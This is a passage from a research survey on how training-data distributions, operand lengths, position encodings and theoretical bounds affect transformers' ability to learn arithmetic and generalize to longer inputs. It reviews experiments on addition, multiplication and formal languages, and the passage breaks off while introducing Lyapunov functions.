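Frequency and difficulty go together in the natural Collatz data, but a data generator can separate them. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on arithmetic expressions modulo 23. Each expression had a length L from 1 to 10, which measures how many operations it combines. One training set had equal numbers of each length. The other sampled lengths with probability proportional to 1/L², which raised the share of length 1 from 10% to about 65% and lowered that of length 10 to 0.6%.

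Both models learned short expressions before long ones. Ranking 5,955 test expressions by when each model learned them gave two rankings with a correlation of 0.87, though they agreed less on expressions learned late. An easy-to-hard order can therefore emerge even if all levels of difficulty are equally common. This comparison measures the order of learning, not which training set produces the better model.

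A follow-up experiment tested which examples are useful at a given point in training. For a partly trained model, the team moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from expressions it had learned early to expressions it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on the stage. Extra examples from much later in the learning order had little or no benefit. Expressions that the model never learned in the original run were so uninformative at this point that replacing their answers with random wrong ones hardly affected training.

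This may help explain the Collatz failure. Pairs with k of 5 or more make up 6% of the natural data, 38% of the log-uniform data and 75% of the uniform data. If an odd-base model cannot yet learn from these pairs, uniform sampling wastes most of its training. But no one has measured which Collatz examples are useful at each stage of training.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The successful changes, such as log-uniform operands and added zeros, mostly kept easy problems common or added more of them. For example, a third of the doubly balanced sorting data has no forced shared digits. In contrast, sampling k uniformly replaced most of the easy Collatz problems with hard ones. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the amount of training needed for logic problems grew fastest with depth when the data contained only the deepest problems, which also fits this pattern.

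*The Power of Power Law* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) found that training with power-law frequencies, where a few skills are common and most are rare, consistently beat uniform training on tasks such as multi-step arithmetic and state tracking. It also proves that power-law data greatly reduce the number of examples needed in a simplified task of combining skills. The Collatz step also combines several operations, so it may benefit similarly, but the theorem does not cover it.

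However, easy problems do not always need to be common. In some large bases, GCD models learned nearly all the divisors when every GCD was equally common, even though this made the easiest pairs rare. Even-base Collatz models also learned with far fewer easy examples. A model may depend less on easy examples when the way numbers are written makes the relevant property easy to detect. The Collatz averages support this explanation, but no experiment has tested it across tasks.

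Too many easy examples can also do harm. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained models on a mix of simple sequences, where each symbol depends only on the previous one, and complex sequences, where it depends on the previous three. As the simple sequences became more common, models took longer to learn the complex ones and tended to treat them as simple. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes another risk in a task where networks learn to order items. Networks are more likely to store the few common orderings when the data are heavily skewed, and more likely to learn a general strategy that also works for new orderings when the data contain many conflicting ones.

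Timing may matter as much as the proportions. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), giving more weight to hard examples sped up training most when limited to the first 2,000 steps. Continuing longer reduced the benefit and could slow training, partly because some examples with a high loss are noise.

For the Collatz step, a direct test would be to train an odd-base model on natural data until it has learned its first few pairs, then switch to uniform k. If the model then learned larger values of k, it would need the natural skew only early in training. If it lost the pairs it had learned, the easy examples would have to stay in the data throughout.

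## What lets arithmetic learned on short numbers carry over to longer ones?

In the Collatz and sorting experiments, models failed on problems that were rare but no longer than those in training. Numbers longer than any in training are a harder case because they lie outside the support of the training distribution. Researchers usually study this case with addition. The same rule applies in every column, so a model that has learned the rule should be able to add numbers of any length.

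### Missing numbers and missing lengths

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. Removing 500 of these numbers from the training data did no harm, and when the model wrote the units digit of each answer first, it scored 100% on the removed numbers. But when the researchers removed all two-digit numbers and kept those with one or three digits, the model could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. Another model, trained on numbers of up to seven digits, failed on eight-digit numbers.

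The training data included both smaller and larger numbers, so size alone does not explain the failure on two digits. One likely cause is how the model represents position. Attention alone ignores token order, so most transformers add a position encoding, which marks where each token stands. If every position has its own learned vector, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example are never trained. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) linked failures on longer inputs to unfamiliar position encodings, even when the encodings represent distances between tokens.

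Models can also learn shortcuts tied to length. One of Lee's models was trained to write out every step of addition on numbers of up to three digits. When given a four-digit number, it dropped a digit and treated the rest as a three-digit number. Adding every column and adding at most three columns give the same answers on the training data.

### How rare are long carries?

Longer numbers can also need longer chains of carries. In 9999 + 1, the units add up to 10, so the last digit of the answer is 0 and a 1 carries to the tens. The tens then add up to 10 as well, as do the hundreds and thousands, which gives 10000. Adding 0 instead of 1 would change every digit of the answer.

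Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 add up to 10 or more and start a carry on their own. Another 45 add up to 8 or less and stop any carry that arrives. Only the 10 pairs that add up to exactly 9 pass a carry on. If all digits are equally likely, the probability that a given column starts a carry and the next k columns all pass it on is

0.45 × (1/10)ᵏ

The pattern in 9999 + 1, where k is 3, has a probability of about 1 in 2,200. A carry that crosses a ten-digit sum in the same way has a probability of about 1 in 2.2 billion.

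Random training data therefore contain few long carries, and random test sets contain even fewer. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30 million sums, with lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 40 digits, and tested them on 1,000 sums of each length up to 100. The table gives the expected number of carries that pass through at least k columns.

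| k | 30 million training sums | 1,000 test sums with 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 237,000 | 44 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 19 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.00004 |

Long carries therefore cannot explain many failures on a test of random sums. Zhou and colleagues found that errors were about equally common with and without carries. A high score on random sums also reveals little about how a model would handle a 100-digit version of 9999 + 1. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) describes an example from the Neural GPU of 2015. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, its best versions could add random numbers with 2,000 digits, but they failed on some highly regular numbers with only a few digits.

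### Separating positions from data

Zhou's best models combined four techniques:

- **Reversed digits.** The units come first in both the problem and the answer.
- **Index hints.** A letter marks each column, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Each example uses a random run of consecutive labels from a list of 102.
- **FIRE position encoding.** It adjusts attention using the distance between two tokens relative to how far into the sequence they are. This ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length.
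- **Randomized positions.** Four tokens might get the positions 3, 17, 20 and 58 instead of 1 to 4. This is Ruoss's method, which raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average across 15 tasks.

After training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best of ten runs with one encoding solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Three other encodings, used with reversed digits and index hints, lost accuracy visibly beyond 60 digits. Without index hints, all four encodings failed on longer sums, and two did poorly even on 40-digit ones. Models trained on ten digits had trouble with eleven mainly because they couldn't find the right column, and they often used digits adjacent to the ones they should have added.

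Randomized positions and index hints give short training examples the positions or labels that would otherwise appear only in long ones. This brings part of the longer problems into the support of the training distribution, so both techniques involve the data as well as the model. A technique's effect also depends on what it is combined with. Randomized positions helped the FIRE position encoding but hurt another encoding, while random spacing between digits hurt FIRE and helped the other.

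The training lengths mattered separately. The table shows how far models with FIRE reached.

| Longest training sums | Training examples | Longest sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits |

The model that generalized least far to longer numbers had four times as many training examples as the one that generalized furthest, so the range of training lengths explains the difference, not the amount of data. This comparison doesn't establish whether a given training length is provably enough.

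These results come from the best runs. Ten models trained on the same data in the same order, from different initial weights, all reached nearly zero training loss and perfect accuracy on the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing only the order of the data had a similar effect. Larger models were not reliably better. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, higher than a model with 268 million.

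In early 2024, the best known result for a transformer working on text was extending addition to 2.5 times the training length. Later methods have gone further, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) puts the range for transformers at two to seven times the training length, with accuracy falling quickly as numbers grow. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that large multiples of the training length remain hard to reach reliably, even with carefully tuned position encodings. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) also calls generalizing to longer operands an open challenge.

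### Reversed answers and written steps

Writing the highest digit first is hard because a carry from any lower column can change it. If the units come first, each new digit depends only on two digits of the problem and one carry. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared both orders on three-digit addition, along with two formats that include intermediate steps.

| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed for perfect accuracy |
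|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 | Not reached; just over 85% with 10,000 |
| Reversed answer | 15 | Roughly 2,500 to 4,000 |
| Digit sums and carries written out | 64 | 2,000 |
| Every step written in detail | 281 | 1,000 |

Detailed steps reduced the number of examples needed, but reversing the answer's digits required the fewest training tokens. For subtraction, a step-by-step format that began by deciding which number was larger did considerably worse than one that subtracted digit by digit and corrected the sign at the end. Most of the first format's errors came from the initial comparison.

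These are gains in learning the training lengths. The model that failed on two and four digits already used reversed answers, and the one that dropped a digit wrote detailed steps. When the digits are reversed, a simple rule for each column is enough, but the model doesn't have to learn that rule. Zhao and colleagues' models still learned the highest digits first.

### How should operand lengths be sampled?

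If both operands are drawn uniformly from the numbers below 1,000, only 0.01% of pairs consist of two one-digit numbers. Lee's team instead built a set of 10,000 sums containing all 100 one-digit pairs, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums. They also balanced the number of carries, with about 2,500 sums each for zero, one, two and three carries. Balancing improved accuracy in all cases, while models trained on uniform pairs did relatively poorly even on two-digit sums.

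Zhou and colleagues concluded that such careful sampling might be unnecessary, since their models did well with what they called naive random sampling. But their generator first chose a length uniformly and then drew two numbers of that length, so it balanced lengths but not carries. Both studies therefore support making short sums common, and Zhou's results suggest that balancing carries matters less when short sums are common.

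### Borrowing length from a related task

Long examples of a different task can also help arithmetic carry over to longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on short additions and longer examples of a related task, all with reversed digits.

| Longer task | Its maximum length | Maximum length of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Column sums without carries, and marking where carries go | 32 digits | 16 digits |
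| Subtraction | 32 digits | 16 digits |
| Multiplication by 3 with written steps | 16 digits | 8 digits |

Models trained on addition alone struggled to add numbers longer than those in training. When models were also trained on one of these additional tasks, the best runs could add numbers about as long as those in that task. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where neither task had training examples.

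The two tasks in the table's top row together contain nearly everything that addition requires. For 58 + 67, the column sums without carries are 015, and the carries are 110. Adding these digit by digit gives the answer, 125. The model therefore practices both parts on long numbers and only has to combine them at a new length. Training on one of the two tasks helped less, and the column sums were more useful than the carries.

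Addition did not improve when the other task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so exposure to long inputs was not enough. The useful tasks may train the model to match columns in two numbers, which copying doesn't require. When transfer succeeded in the arithmetic tasks, the model tended to use the same attention heads for both tasks.

The effect was unstable. Five models trained on the same data from different initial weights gave clearly different results, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Transfer was strongest when the maximum lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two. It was also stronger with rotary position encoding, which many language models use, than with no position encoding. Earlier work had favored omitting position encoding for length generalization.

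Pretraining on ordinary text and code had a similar benefit. The team fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short reversed additions. After fine-tuning, versions with more pretraining extended the skill to longer numbers, even though the fully pretrained model could barely do the task before fine-tuning.

### Four stages of failure

Models can fail on longer numbers for several reasons that a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated these reasons by training very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums cover all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, which are the only single-column rules a longer sum needs, but the models still failed on three-digit numbers.

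A change in layout caused the earliest failure. A model that solved 92.0% of sums written like 49+07=056 solved only 0.08% of the same sums when each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056. Position encodings designed around place value or symmetry made individual digits more accurate, but accuracy on complete answers stayed near zero. Adding the same 10,000 sums to the training data in the new layout raised accuracy there to 44.3%, but accuracy in the old layout fell to 58.9%. The 44.3% does not show generalization, because the model had trained on those sums in that layout.

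The next error was in the hundreds place. In sums of numbers below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and shows only whether the tens produced a carry. Models that had learned both layouts still used the digit only to mark a carry in three-digit addition, and almost all their answers were wrong. Shintani then added training examples aimed at this mistake. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share of answers with the top two digits correct rose from 0.02% to 68.9%, but only 3.3% of complete answers were right. Adding an equal amount of duplicated training data instead had almost no effect.

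The remaining problem was getting the upper and lower digits right in the same answer. Shintani started with models whose carry problem had been partly repaired and compared equal-sized sets of additional examples.

| Added examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Focused on upper digits | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
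| Focused on lower digits | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits together with correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

The ranking was similar in a larger, two-layer model. By then, in at least 95% of wrong answers whose top two digits were right, only the tens digit was wrong. It tended to be too low when the tens produced no carry and too high when they did. Examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, averaged over ten seeds.

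Each repair changed the training data, so the later scores do not measure generalization from two-digit sums alone. They show why adding one kind of data may appear useless, because it can remove one obstacle while another still makes every answer wrong. The models were far smaller than Zhou's, and larger models may not fail in the same order.

### Training on a model's own answers

An ordinary transformer can also learn to handle longer numbers by creating its own training data. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a 14-million-parameter model that could add reversed numbers of up to 16 digits. Such models can often solve some problems one digit longer than any in their training data. In each round, the model answered 50,000 sums with one more digit than before, then trained on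 its own answers along with the earlier data. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on numbers of up to 100 digits without being given correct answers for any longer than 16 digits.

With numbers in ordinary order, errors accumulated and accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. The model's wrong answers were often too short, so the team discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, a model that started with ten digits had above 98% accuracy on numbers of up to 70 digits.

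Multiplication required more checking. Without filtering, a model that started with five-digit numbers and wrote out its steps solved only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit problems after seven rounds. The researchers then trained five models and kept only answers that at least four of them agreed on, which raised the accuracy of the new training data for five-by-six-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. Together with the length filter, this gave nearly perfect results up to nine-by-nine digits after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten-by-ten digits in 19 rounds. However, the faster schedules for addition and copying chose the next lengths using test accuracy, which would not normally be available.

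With this method, the model labels examples of each new length and then trains on them, so it only ever has to generalize a little further. Lee and colleagues compare it to an automated form of priming, which adds a few correctly labeled long examples to the training set. The main danger is that the model's wrong answers also enter the training data. Models became less accurate on examples they had mislabeled, but after 20 rounds they could tolerate a surprising number of these errors and still extend to longer sums.

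### Learning the steps instead of the answers

The models that extend furthest beyond the lengths they were trained on are not standard transformers, and they learn from richer data. In the 2026 study, Papazov and colleagues place an addition problem on an unlimited grid, where a program adds the numbers by the method taught in school. At each step, the program reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighboring cell. The model's training data includes what the program reads and writes and how it moves, but not the program's internal state.

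The learner is a small network that carries a vector h from step to step. When it reads the symbol x, it computes

new h = A[x] · h

scores for what to write = B[x] · h

scores for where to move = C[x] · h

and takes the highest-scoring symbol and move. Training sets the matrices A, B and C for each symbol, as well as the initial h. The network has no attention and no position encoding. Because it sees one cell at a time, a longer sum needs more steps but never presents an unfamiliar position.

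The training set contained 25 traces for binary addition or 250 for decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits. Several runs made no errors up to the testing limit of 5,000 digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines takes 50,070,010 consecutive correct steps, while the longest addition traces in training have about 70. An earlier version of the work reached 3,850 digits in binary and 2,450 in decimal before running out of memory. For multiplication, training on numbers of at most five digits generalized to 1,000 digits, the testing limit.

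The tests at a given length used ten random pairs and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, the kind of regular input on which the Neural GPU failed. The repeated-digit pairs never make a carry pass through columns that sum to 9, as happens in 9999 + 1. All their columns have the same sum, so if that sum is 9, no carry ever starts. The researchers therefore also extracted explicit rule tables from trained networks. GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that these tables add numbers of any length correctly, and the researchers checked the proofs. The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under additional assumptions, which the experiments support.

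Short traces alone do not guarantee this outcome. The team built a faulty controller that matches every binary addition trace of up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. Models large enough to represent such solutions usually did not learn them, for reasons that remain unclear. Success also depended on the learning-rate schedule, and longer training did not always help. Two older kinds of recurrent network also reached the limits on binary addition and multiplication when given the same traces and grid, so the result doesn't depend on this particular network.

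Some architectures fail on longer numbers even with step-by-step data and a suitable layout. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, put the products of all pairs of bits from two binary numbers on a grid, so that the rest of the multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the single-step update rule from numbers of two to six bits. By applying the rule repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 bits. Transformers with the same grid and training data also learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when they had to repeat those steps on longer numbers, their accuracy fell to zero.

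## How long must the longest training examples be?

Zhou's addition models generalized to much longer sums only when their training sums were long enough, but experiments alone cannot guarantee that a particular length is sufficient. Several recent theorems address whether there is a finite length N such that any sufficiently simple transformer that is correct on every input up to length N is also correct on every longer input.

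### Why simplicity matters

Without a limit on the complexity of the rules, no such N exists, because for any N some rule gives the right answer up to length N and the wrong answer after that. The theory therefore assigns each rule a complexity, such as the length of its shortest description, and considers only rules up to a given complexity.

If there are finitely many such rules, a suitable N must exist. Any two different rules disagree on at least one input, so each pair has a shortest input on which they disagree. N can be the length of the longest of these inputs. Among these rules, only the true one then fits all inputs up to length N, so a learner that picks the simplest fitting rule will find it.

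In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) distinguish two guarantees. Length generalization in the limit means that for each true rule, some finite maximum training length N is sufficient. The non-asymptotic version also requires a way to compute a sufficient N from the rule's complexity. For finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and have c internal states, N = 2c − 2 is enough. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as parentheses, N is always finite but no computable bound exists.

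### Which tasks qualify?

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to transformers with learned position encodings or none. Its idealized learner has the right outputs for every input of up to n/2 symbols, and it picks a transformer that is close to the simplest of those that fit these outputs. Complexity is measured by adding up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention based on position alone.

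If one idealized transformer can solve the task at every length, the learner's choice is provably right on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. This transformer must use position only to look at a fixed number of neighbors or to follow a repeating pattern. Every task with a program in C-RASP, a small language for counting symbols and comparing the counts, meets this condition. For example, a C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s with two counts and a comparison. No C-RASP program can decide whether the number of 1s is odd.

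Addition of n-digit numbers does not qualify either. In a transformer that meets the condition, the information passed from the first half of the input to the second fits into a number of bits proportional to log n. If each half is one operand, addition requires all n digits of the first. This proof applies to plain strings of digits, without the index hints that Zhou's models used. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that tasks outside the class require a larger model or larger weights for longer inputs, so a preference for simple solutions works against length generalization.

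Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training transformers on lengths up to 50 and testing them on lengths from 101 to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 of 17 simple formal languages that had a C-RASP program, and failed on those that provably had no C-RASP program. But the theorem does not give the size of N, and it assumes the learner has every input up to length n/2 rather than a sample.

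### The first numerical bounds

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives bounds for transformers with one or two layers. The proof shows that a short string can stand in for a long one. For instance, if a task depends only on the share of ones, a string of seven ones and three zeros can stand in for a string of 700 ones and 300 zeros. Two transformers that agree on all short strings must therefore nearly agree on long strings.

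The required length grows with the size of the weights, the number of different symbols and the desired accuracy. In experiments, the error leveled off as test strings got longer, and at a lower value when the training strings were longer, which matches the theory qualitatively.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no computable bound exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting. For any polynomial equation, they construct a program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts are a whole-number solution. If a bound N were computable, one could determine whether the equation has a solution by checking all strings up to length N. But no algorithm can do this for every equation, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

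A bound does exist for fixed-precision transformers, which round every intermediate result to one of a finite set of values. Such a model can check whether a string contains at least five 1s, but it cannot compare two counts that grow without limit. Yang and colleagues show that it is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to train on strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program equivalent to the transformer. The restriction to fixed precision excludes some tasks on which real transformers generalize well, such as finding the majority symbol.

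The number of training strings matters as well as their length. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, use this to explain an apparent counterexample to the prediction that transformers generalize to longer strings on C-RASP tasks. Deciding whether a string has an even number of a's is a C-RASP task if the string may contain at most k of them, yet transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even for k = 50. Under the paper's upper bound, the number of training strings needed for this task may grow exponentially with k. The number needed to check only whether a string has more than k a's grows at most polynomially, and transformers generalized much better on that task. An upper bound doesn't prove that the harder task needs so many strings, but it means the failure need not contradict the prediction.

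### Long strings against many strings

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the length and the number of training strings together. Their transformers have fixed precision, any number of layers and no position encoding. The true rule is itself such a transformer, called the teacher. The learned model, called the student, is at least as large as the teacher and fits the training data.

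If a teacher answers yes once a string contains three 1s and a student always answers no, an automaton can detect their disagreement by counting the 1s up to three. Each 1 moves it forward, each 0 leaves it in place, and it never moves back. Henry and colleagues show that an automaton with this one-way structure can detect the disagreement between any two fixed-precision transformers. Deleting the symbols that leave the automaton in place gives a shorter string on which the two transformers still disagree. The shortest string on which they disagree is therefore no longer than the automaton's longest possible chain of forward moves.

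That chain has at most C moves, where C is the smaller of these two numbers:

C₀ = r · (L·D·q^(h+1) + L′·D′·q^(h′+1)) + 1

C₁ = the number of ways to choose s items from r·L + s

Here L is the student's number of layers, D its width and h its width per attention head, and L′, D′ and h′ are the corresponding values for the teacher. The alphabet has s symbols, each number in the computation can take q values, and r is a constant that depends on the precision. If the student and teacher agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

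In practice, a student trains on a sample and may still make some errors. Suppose that it errs on at most a share ε of all strings with up to K symbols. Its error rate then stays below 3ε at every greater length, provided that

K ≥ s · (C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C·ln(1/ε)))

With two symbols, C = 10 and ε = 1%, this gives K = 51. In the proof, each random symbol moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a state it cannot leave. After K symbols, the automaton has reached such a state on nearly every string, so more symbols rarely change whether the two transformers disagree.

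To get the error down to ε at the training lengths, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (B · ln q + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

training strings. The size of B depends on how the learner chooses. If it may return any student that fits the data, B grows roughly with L·D², the number of weights in the student. Henry and colleagues also analyze a learner called Guess & Check, which draws random weights until they fit all the training data. It favors rules that many settings of the weights produce. For this learner, B grows with L′·D′² + D·D′·(L + L′) + s·D, so doubling the student's width at most doubles B instead of roughly quadrupling it.

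### A worked example of the trade-off

The main result combines length and number in one bound on the error at all lengths from K upward:

error ≤ (s / (s − 1)) · (B · ln q + 3 ln(2/δ)) / (N · a(K))

The factor a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability 1/s. It measures how often a training string is long enough to reveal a disagreement.

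Take s = 2 and C = 10 again, and suppose that 1,000 strings would achieve the target error if their length were unlimited. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Maximum number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | No guarantee | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024,000 | 10.2 million |
| 12 | 1.9% | about 51,800 | 622,000 |
| 15 | 15.1% | about 6,630 | 99,000 |
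| 20 | 58.8% | about 1,700 | 34,000 |
| 25 | 88.5% | about 1,130 | 28,000 |
| 40 | 99.97% | about 1,000 | 40,000 |

Increasing the length from 10 to 12 symbols reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of 20. Beyond 25 symbols, the extra length adds more tokens than it saves. In general, a training length of s·C guarantees the target error with at most twice as many tokens as the best length. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks and input distributions for which the error must be at least a constant times B/(N·a(K)), for a suitably defined B, so the interaction between the length and number of strings is not just a product of the proof technique.

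These figures assume that all strings of up to K symbols are equally likely, so at least half of them have the full length. If a generator first draws the length uniformly, as Zhou's did, the bound uses a(K/2) instead of a(K), and the longest examples must be about twice as long for a similar guarantee.

### What the experiments checked

Henry and colleagues tested the predictions with ordinary 32-bit transformers trained by gradient descent on three kinds of task:

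- deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains at least k alternating blocks
- deciding whether every letter of a k-letter alphabet has appeared
- listing which letters have followed the current letter earlier in the string

Each configuration was trained with ten random seeds. Only runs with perfect training accuracy were kept, and each resulting model was tested on 2,000 new strings. In the main comparison, the test strings were five times as long as the training strings. For a fixed number of training tokens, training on fewer, longer strings typically gave the best accuracy.

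The 15-letter alphabet task shows why longer training strings help. A random string of 15 letters has about a three-in-a-million chance of containing all 15, so a training set of 256 such strings would almost certainly have no positive examples. About 80% of random 62-letter strings contain all 15. Longer strings also provide more positions with a known answer, but their advantage remained when the number of those positions was held fixed.

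As predicted, more complex tasks generally needed more and longer strings. In two of the three families, however, the alphabet grew with the teacher, so the experiments do not separate their effects. The student's size mattered less than the bounds suggest, and its effect was inconsistent. For the alphabet task, adding layers made generalization considerably worse, while adding attention heads improved it. Some results come from very few runs because the other seeds did not reach perfect training accuracy.

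### How far the bounds are from practice

The experiments support the shape of the trade-off, but the bounds are far too large to be useful for choosing a training length. Both C₀ and C₁ grow with precision, and a 32-bit number can take more than four billion values. For the students in one set of alphabet experiments, with 30 heads and a width of 360, C₀ exceeds 10¹²⁵, though C₁ may be smaller.

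The required training length must depend to some extent on precision. Henry and colleagues construct two small transformers that agree on strings too short to make a sum in one of them overflow, and disagree on all longer strings. Higher precision raises the length at which the sum overflows, so longer training strings are needed to tell the two apart.

The distribution of symbols can matter as much as the length. In the alternating-block experiments, each letter had only a 5% chance of differing from the previous one. To make about 80% of strings starting with the letter *a* contain six blocks, the researchers used strings of 135 letters. If letters had switched half the time, 13 letters would have been enough. The trade-off theorem also covers uneven distributions, but a(K) then depends on how quickly the rare symbols or combinations appear. Izzo and colleagues point out that no bound is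 possible if long strings use symbols that never occur in short ones. Shintani's two-digit sums had a similar gap, since their hundreds digit was never above 1.

Gradient descent also does not necessarily find the simplest solution, or the one Guess & Check would find. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) found that the learning rate affects which solution a recurrent network learns when several fit the training data perfectly but differ on longer inputs. Earlier work had found that large learning rates help transformers generalize to longer inputs. The position encoding also affects which solution is learned. On a task of selecting a token by its position, *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found that the learned rule carried over to longer inputs with rotary encodings but was tied to the training range with absolute encodings.

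Some evidence supports the idea behind Guess & Check, that training favors rules that many weight settings produce. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculated the share of all weight settings that solve a task exactly at length n. They then trained one-layer transformers on lengths up to 51 and tested them at ten times that length.

| Task | Share of weight settings | Accuracy |
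|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | Constant | 100% |
| Find the majority symbol | Proportional to 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Return the symbol at a given position | Proportional to 1/n³ | 59.6% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the model hardly generalized to longer inputs on the last task, although it could express the task and had learned it at the training lengths. When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that the share fell only as 1/n, accuracy rose to 85.1%. In an exception to this pattern, the share for the majority task shrank faster with a different position encoding, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%.

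For arithmetic, the theory provides no sufficient training length, even in principle, because fixed-precision transformers are a subset of the class that excludes plain addition. Experiments still suggest that longer training examples help. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to three billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30 digits did carry over to 60, and beyond a certain amount, more training data made little difference.

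## What can a small added set, or repeated examples, change?

A model may need only a few longer training examples to handle longer problems. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) added 50 multiplication examples with 35-digit numbers to a training set of short ones, and the model learned to multiply numbers of that length. This method changes the finished data set without changing the generator. Repeating some of the examples is just as convenient, and in one task a model learned nothing without repetition.

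### Fifty long numbers

The task was to multiply a number by another of up to three digits. The training set contained 5,000 first operands of up to five digits, which the program kept pairing with newly drawn second operands. The models solved nearly every five-digit problem but no six-digit ones. Relative position encodings, which mark the distance between tokens, did not help, although they had let models trained on five-digit addition problems add 15-digit numbers with 98% accuracy.

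The researchers first tried fine-tuning, training the model on short problems and then only on long ones. It needed 1,000 numbers with 35 digits to learn the long problems, and afterwards it could no longer solve five-digit problems. Priming mixes the long numbers into the training set from the start. The model came close to 100% accuracy at both lengths with 50 of them, or 1% of the set, but did not learn the long problems with fewer than 25.

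The number of long examples needed grew slowly with the rest of the data, from 30 in a set of 1,000 to 100 in a set of 100,000. It also depended on the target length, and six-digit problems needed only 10.

Priming with 35-digit numbers puts 35-digit problems inside the training set's support, so solving them is not extrapolation in the strict sense. The test numbers are new, but their length is familiar. Primed models still failed on lengths missing from the training set. A model primed with 35-digit numbers did not learn any of the lengths between 5 and 35, and a model primed with even lengths solved only even lengths. Covering every length from 6 to 35 with over 95% accuracy required 500 long numbers.

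These gaps make it unlikely that the 50 examples taught the model a general procedure, because that would also work for 34 digits. Fifty examples are also far too few to teach 35-digit multiplication from scratch. The model probably learned most of what it needed from the short problems, and learned from the long ones how to apply it at one length.

### A problem with no general solution method

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, added a few examples in the same way for a problem that mathematicians cannot solve in general. A dynamical system x′ = f(x) gives the velocity of a moving point at each position x. Its equilibrium at the origin is stable if a point that starts close enough to the origin stays close forever. One can prove stability by finding a Lyapunov function V, which must meet these conditions:

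- V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit far from the origin.
- ∇V · f ≤ 0 everywhere, where ∇V is the gradient of V.

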